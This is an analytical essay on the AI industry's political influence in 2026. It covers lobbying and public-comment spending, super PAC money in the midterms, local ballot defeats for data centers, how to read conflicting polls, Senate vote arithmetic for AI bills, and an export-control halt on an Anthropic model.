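The labs themselves spend little on federal lobbying. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million in the first half of 2026. Each figure was either a record or close to triple earlier spending. But at its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $3.53 million of revenue in less than half an hour, so a lack of money doesn't seem to have limited the labs' lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported another spike in the third quarter, as the prospect of regulation grew.

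Companies can also influence agencies through public comments on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should have cited more. However, the study measured citations, not influence, and a company may give an agency its most useful information in a private meeting.

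### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors spent far more on the midterm elections than on lobbying. By late September, AI developers and a few individuals had given over $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Leading the Future, a group whose backers included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation, while Public First, partly funded by Anthropic, wanted stricter rules.

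| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. If the 48 candidates it backed had an average 85% chance of winning without its help, about 41 would have won anyway. It fared worse in a difficult race in South Carolina, where a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million to help Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

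The group's best-known success came in June, when Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Public First spent nearly twice as much as the group in the race and lost, so the amount of money did not decide it. The defeat may still have frightened other legislators who were considering strict AI bills. But it also angered many OpenAI employees, and after they protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, three times what the group had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it in October.

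Politicians did not reliably agree with the donors who helped them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then backed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original law, both won House seats with help from Public First. The Democratic wave makes it hard to credit either group with many victories.

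### Local votes against data centers

On November 3 the industry lost 40 of the 41 local votes on data centers that Ballotpedia counted across ten US states. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped them, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review requirement.

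Other counts differ. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* listed 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) listed 47, with two results still to come. The totals probably differ because the counts include different things. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, for example, decided four zoning changes at once, and voters in Piqua removed three city commissioners who had approved a data center for Meta. In every count, the industry lost nearly everywhere.

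Olson's theory can explain these defeats, because a data center puts heavy costs on a small group of neighbors. Suppose a data center would cut the value of the 20 nearest homes by $50,000 each, and spending $5,000 on leaflets and signs would raise the chance of a ban by 20 percentage points. Each owner's expected gain is $10,000, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. That makes the neighbors a privileged group, like the five firms in the first worked example, and everyone else in town only has to vote. Neighbors also know one another and can attend the same council meeting, unlike people spread across a whole country who worry about AI.

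The developer often has less at stake in any one town because it can build elsewhere. Governing reported that after a California city proposed a ban, the firm behind a planned data center withdrew in March 2026 and stayed out of the campaign. The measure passed in June without formal opposition. That case doesn't fit the claim by Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes data centers, that the industry outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 nationwide in November. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) repeats the figure without an independent check. If the figure is even roughly right, the industry's spending had very little effect.

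The new limits are narrower than the results suggest. Many apply only to facilities above a set size, typically 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). State law often protects projects that already have approval. The bans may even benefit owners of existing data centers, who would face less new competition and could charge higher rents. In Ohio, projects with permits will largely go ahead, though campaigners want to amend the state constitution to prohibit large new data centers, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

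### How 56% and 1% can both be right

Polls seem to disagree about how much AI mattered in the congressional elections. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote, and another 33% called them a major one. But Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last in his firm's survey, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote.

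Voters can call several issues major but name only one as the main reason for their vote, so 56% could call AI a major factor even if only 1% named it as their main reason. People also tend to agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, so the 56% may overstate how many had thought about AI. The 1% could understate its importance, because a voter who blamed data centers for a high electricity bill might have answered "the economy". Buchanan gave his figure in a webinar, without the wording of the question.

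Exit polls support this reading, since the economy, corruption and the state of democracy ranked above data centers, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and won by about five points. If one voter in a hundred had switched to Brown because of AI, that would account for two points of his margin, too few to decide the race. Keith Durkin, an Ohio professor quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), also cautioned against directly attributing candidates' defeats to data centers.

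Politicians reacted as though they could lose votes over the issue. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had wanted his state to be the center of AI development, announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing new permits for data centers. Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only" and won. The case shows that public anger can quickly outweigh an industry's support, but that a restriction can easily weaken once officials have to carry it out.

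### Whether opponents of data centers want to restrain AI

Most people who oppose a local data center give reasons that have little to do with advanced AI. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, reported by Talking Points Memo (2026), 65% opposed building one in their community. When asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Angela Huffman, who helped organize opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she did not oppose AI in general.

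Attitudes to data centers and to AI are nevertheless connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would harm society more than help it. Some people may have used the vote to express a wider worry about AI, because a data center is one of the few parts of the industry that a town can refuse. Which attitude shapes the other is uncertain, since a noisy data center next door could also worsen someone's opinion of AI.

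The votes are therefore good evidence that people want control over what companies build near them, but weak evidence that they would fight for a cap on training. A cap wouldn't protect any particular neighborhood, so nobody would have the concentrated stake that drove the local campaigns. Companies could also reduce the opposition without slowing AI. Two days after the elections, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its data centers' electricity and infrastructure. If residents mainly object to their bills, this could satisfy many of them.

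Local bans on data centers could still restrain AI regardless of why people voted for them, because companies need new data centers to train larger models and serve more users. One town's refusal only moves a project, but refusals by many towns or a whole state would raise costs and cause delays. Some candidates have also tried to link opposition to data centers with restrictions on AI itself. William Lawrence, a Democrat elected to the House from Michigan, centered his campaign on opposition to local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

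### Sixty votes in the Senate

After the elections, the industry's main defense in Washington is still that most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. From January 2027 Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Even with every Democratic senator's support, an AI bill would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the elections that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

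When the industry persuades a Democrat to oppose a bill, the bill's supporters have to find another Republican, which may help explain why Leading the Future gave money to safe candidates in both parties. Its money could do little to change who won those seats, but it may have bought access to people who will be in Congress for years. Many of these candidates favor some regulation without committing to a particular bill, so they could oppose one without breaking their promises.

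The 60-vote rule also obstructs the industry when it wants a new law. Now that the attempt to override state laws through a budget bill has failed, a separate preemption bill would need at least 16 Democratic votes in the next Senate, even if every Republican supported it. A deadlock would probably leave the industry with no federal restriction and no federal protection from state laws, which neither side has sought. Bills that offer something to both sides have better prospects. On November 9 the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from data centers' costs.

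The executive branch can restrict a model without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the government used export controls to halt the release of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. The halt did not last, and 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic had released an updated version, Fable 5.1, by September. While in force, the halt restrained a frontier lab more than any American law had. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst quoted in the Greek account of the Financial Times report, likened such decisions to letters to one company, unlike rules that apply consistently to all. The government can stop a lab this way without warning, and the lab can get the decision reversed by persuading a few officials, also without a public vote.
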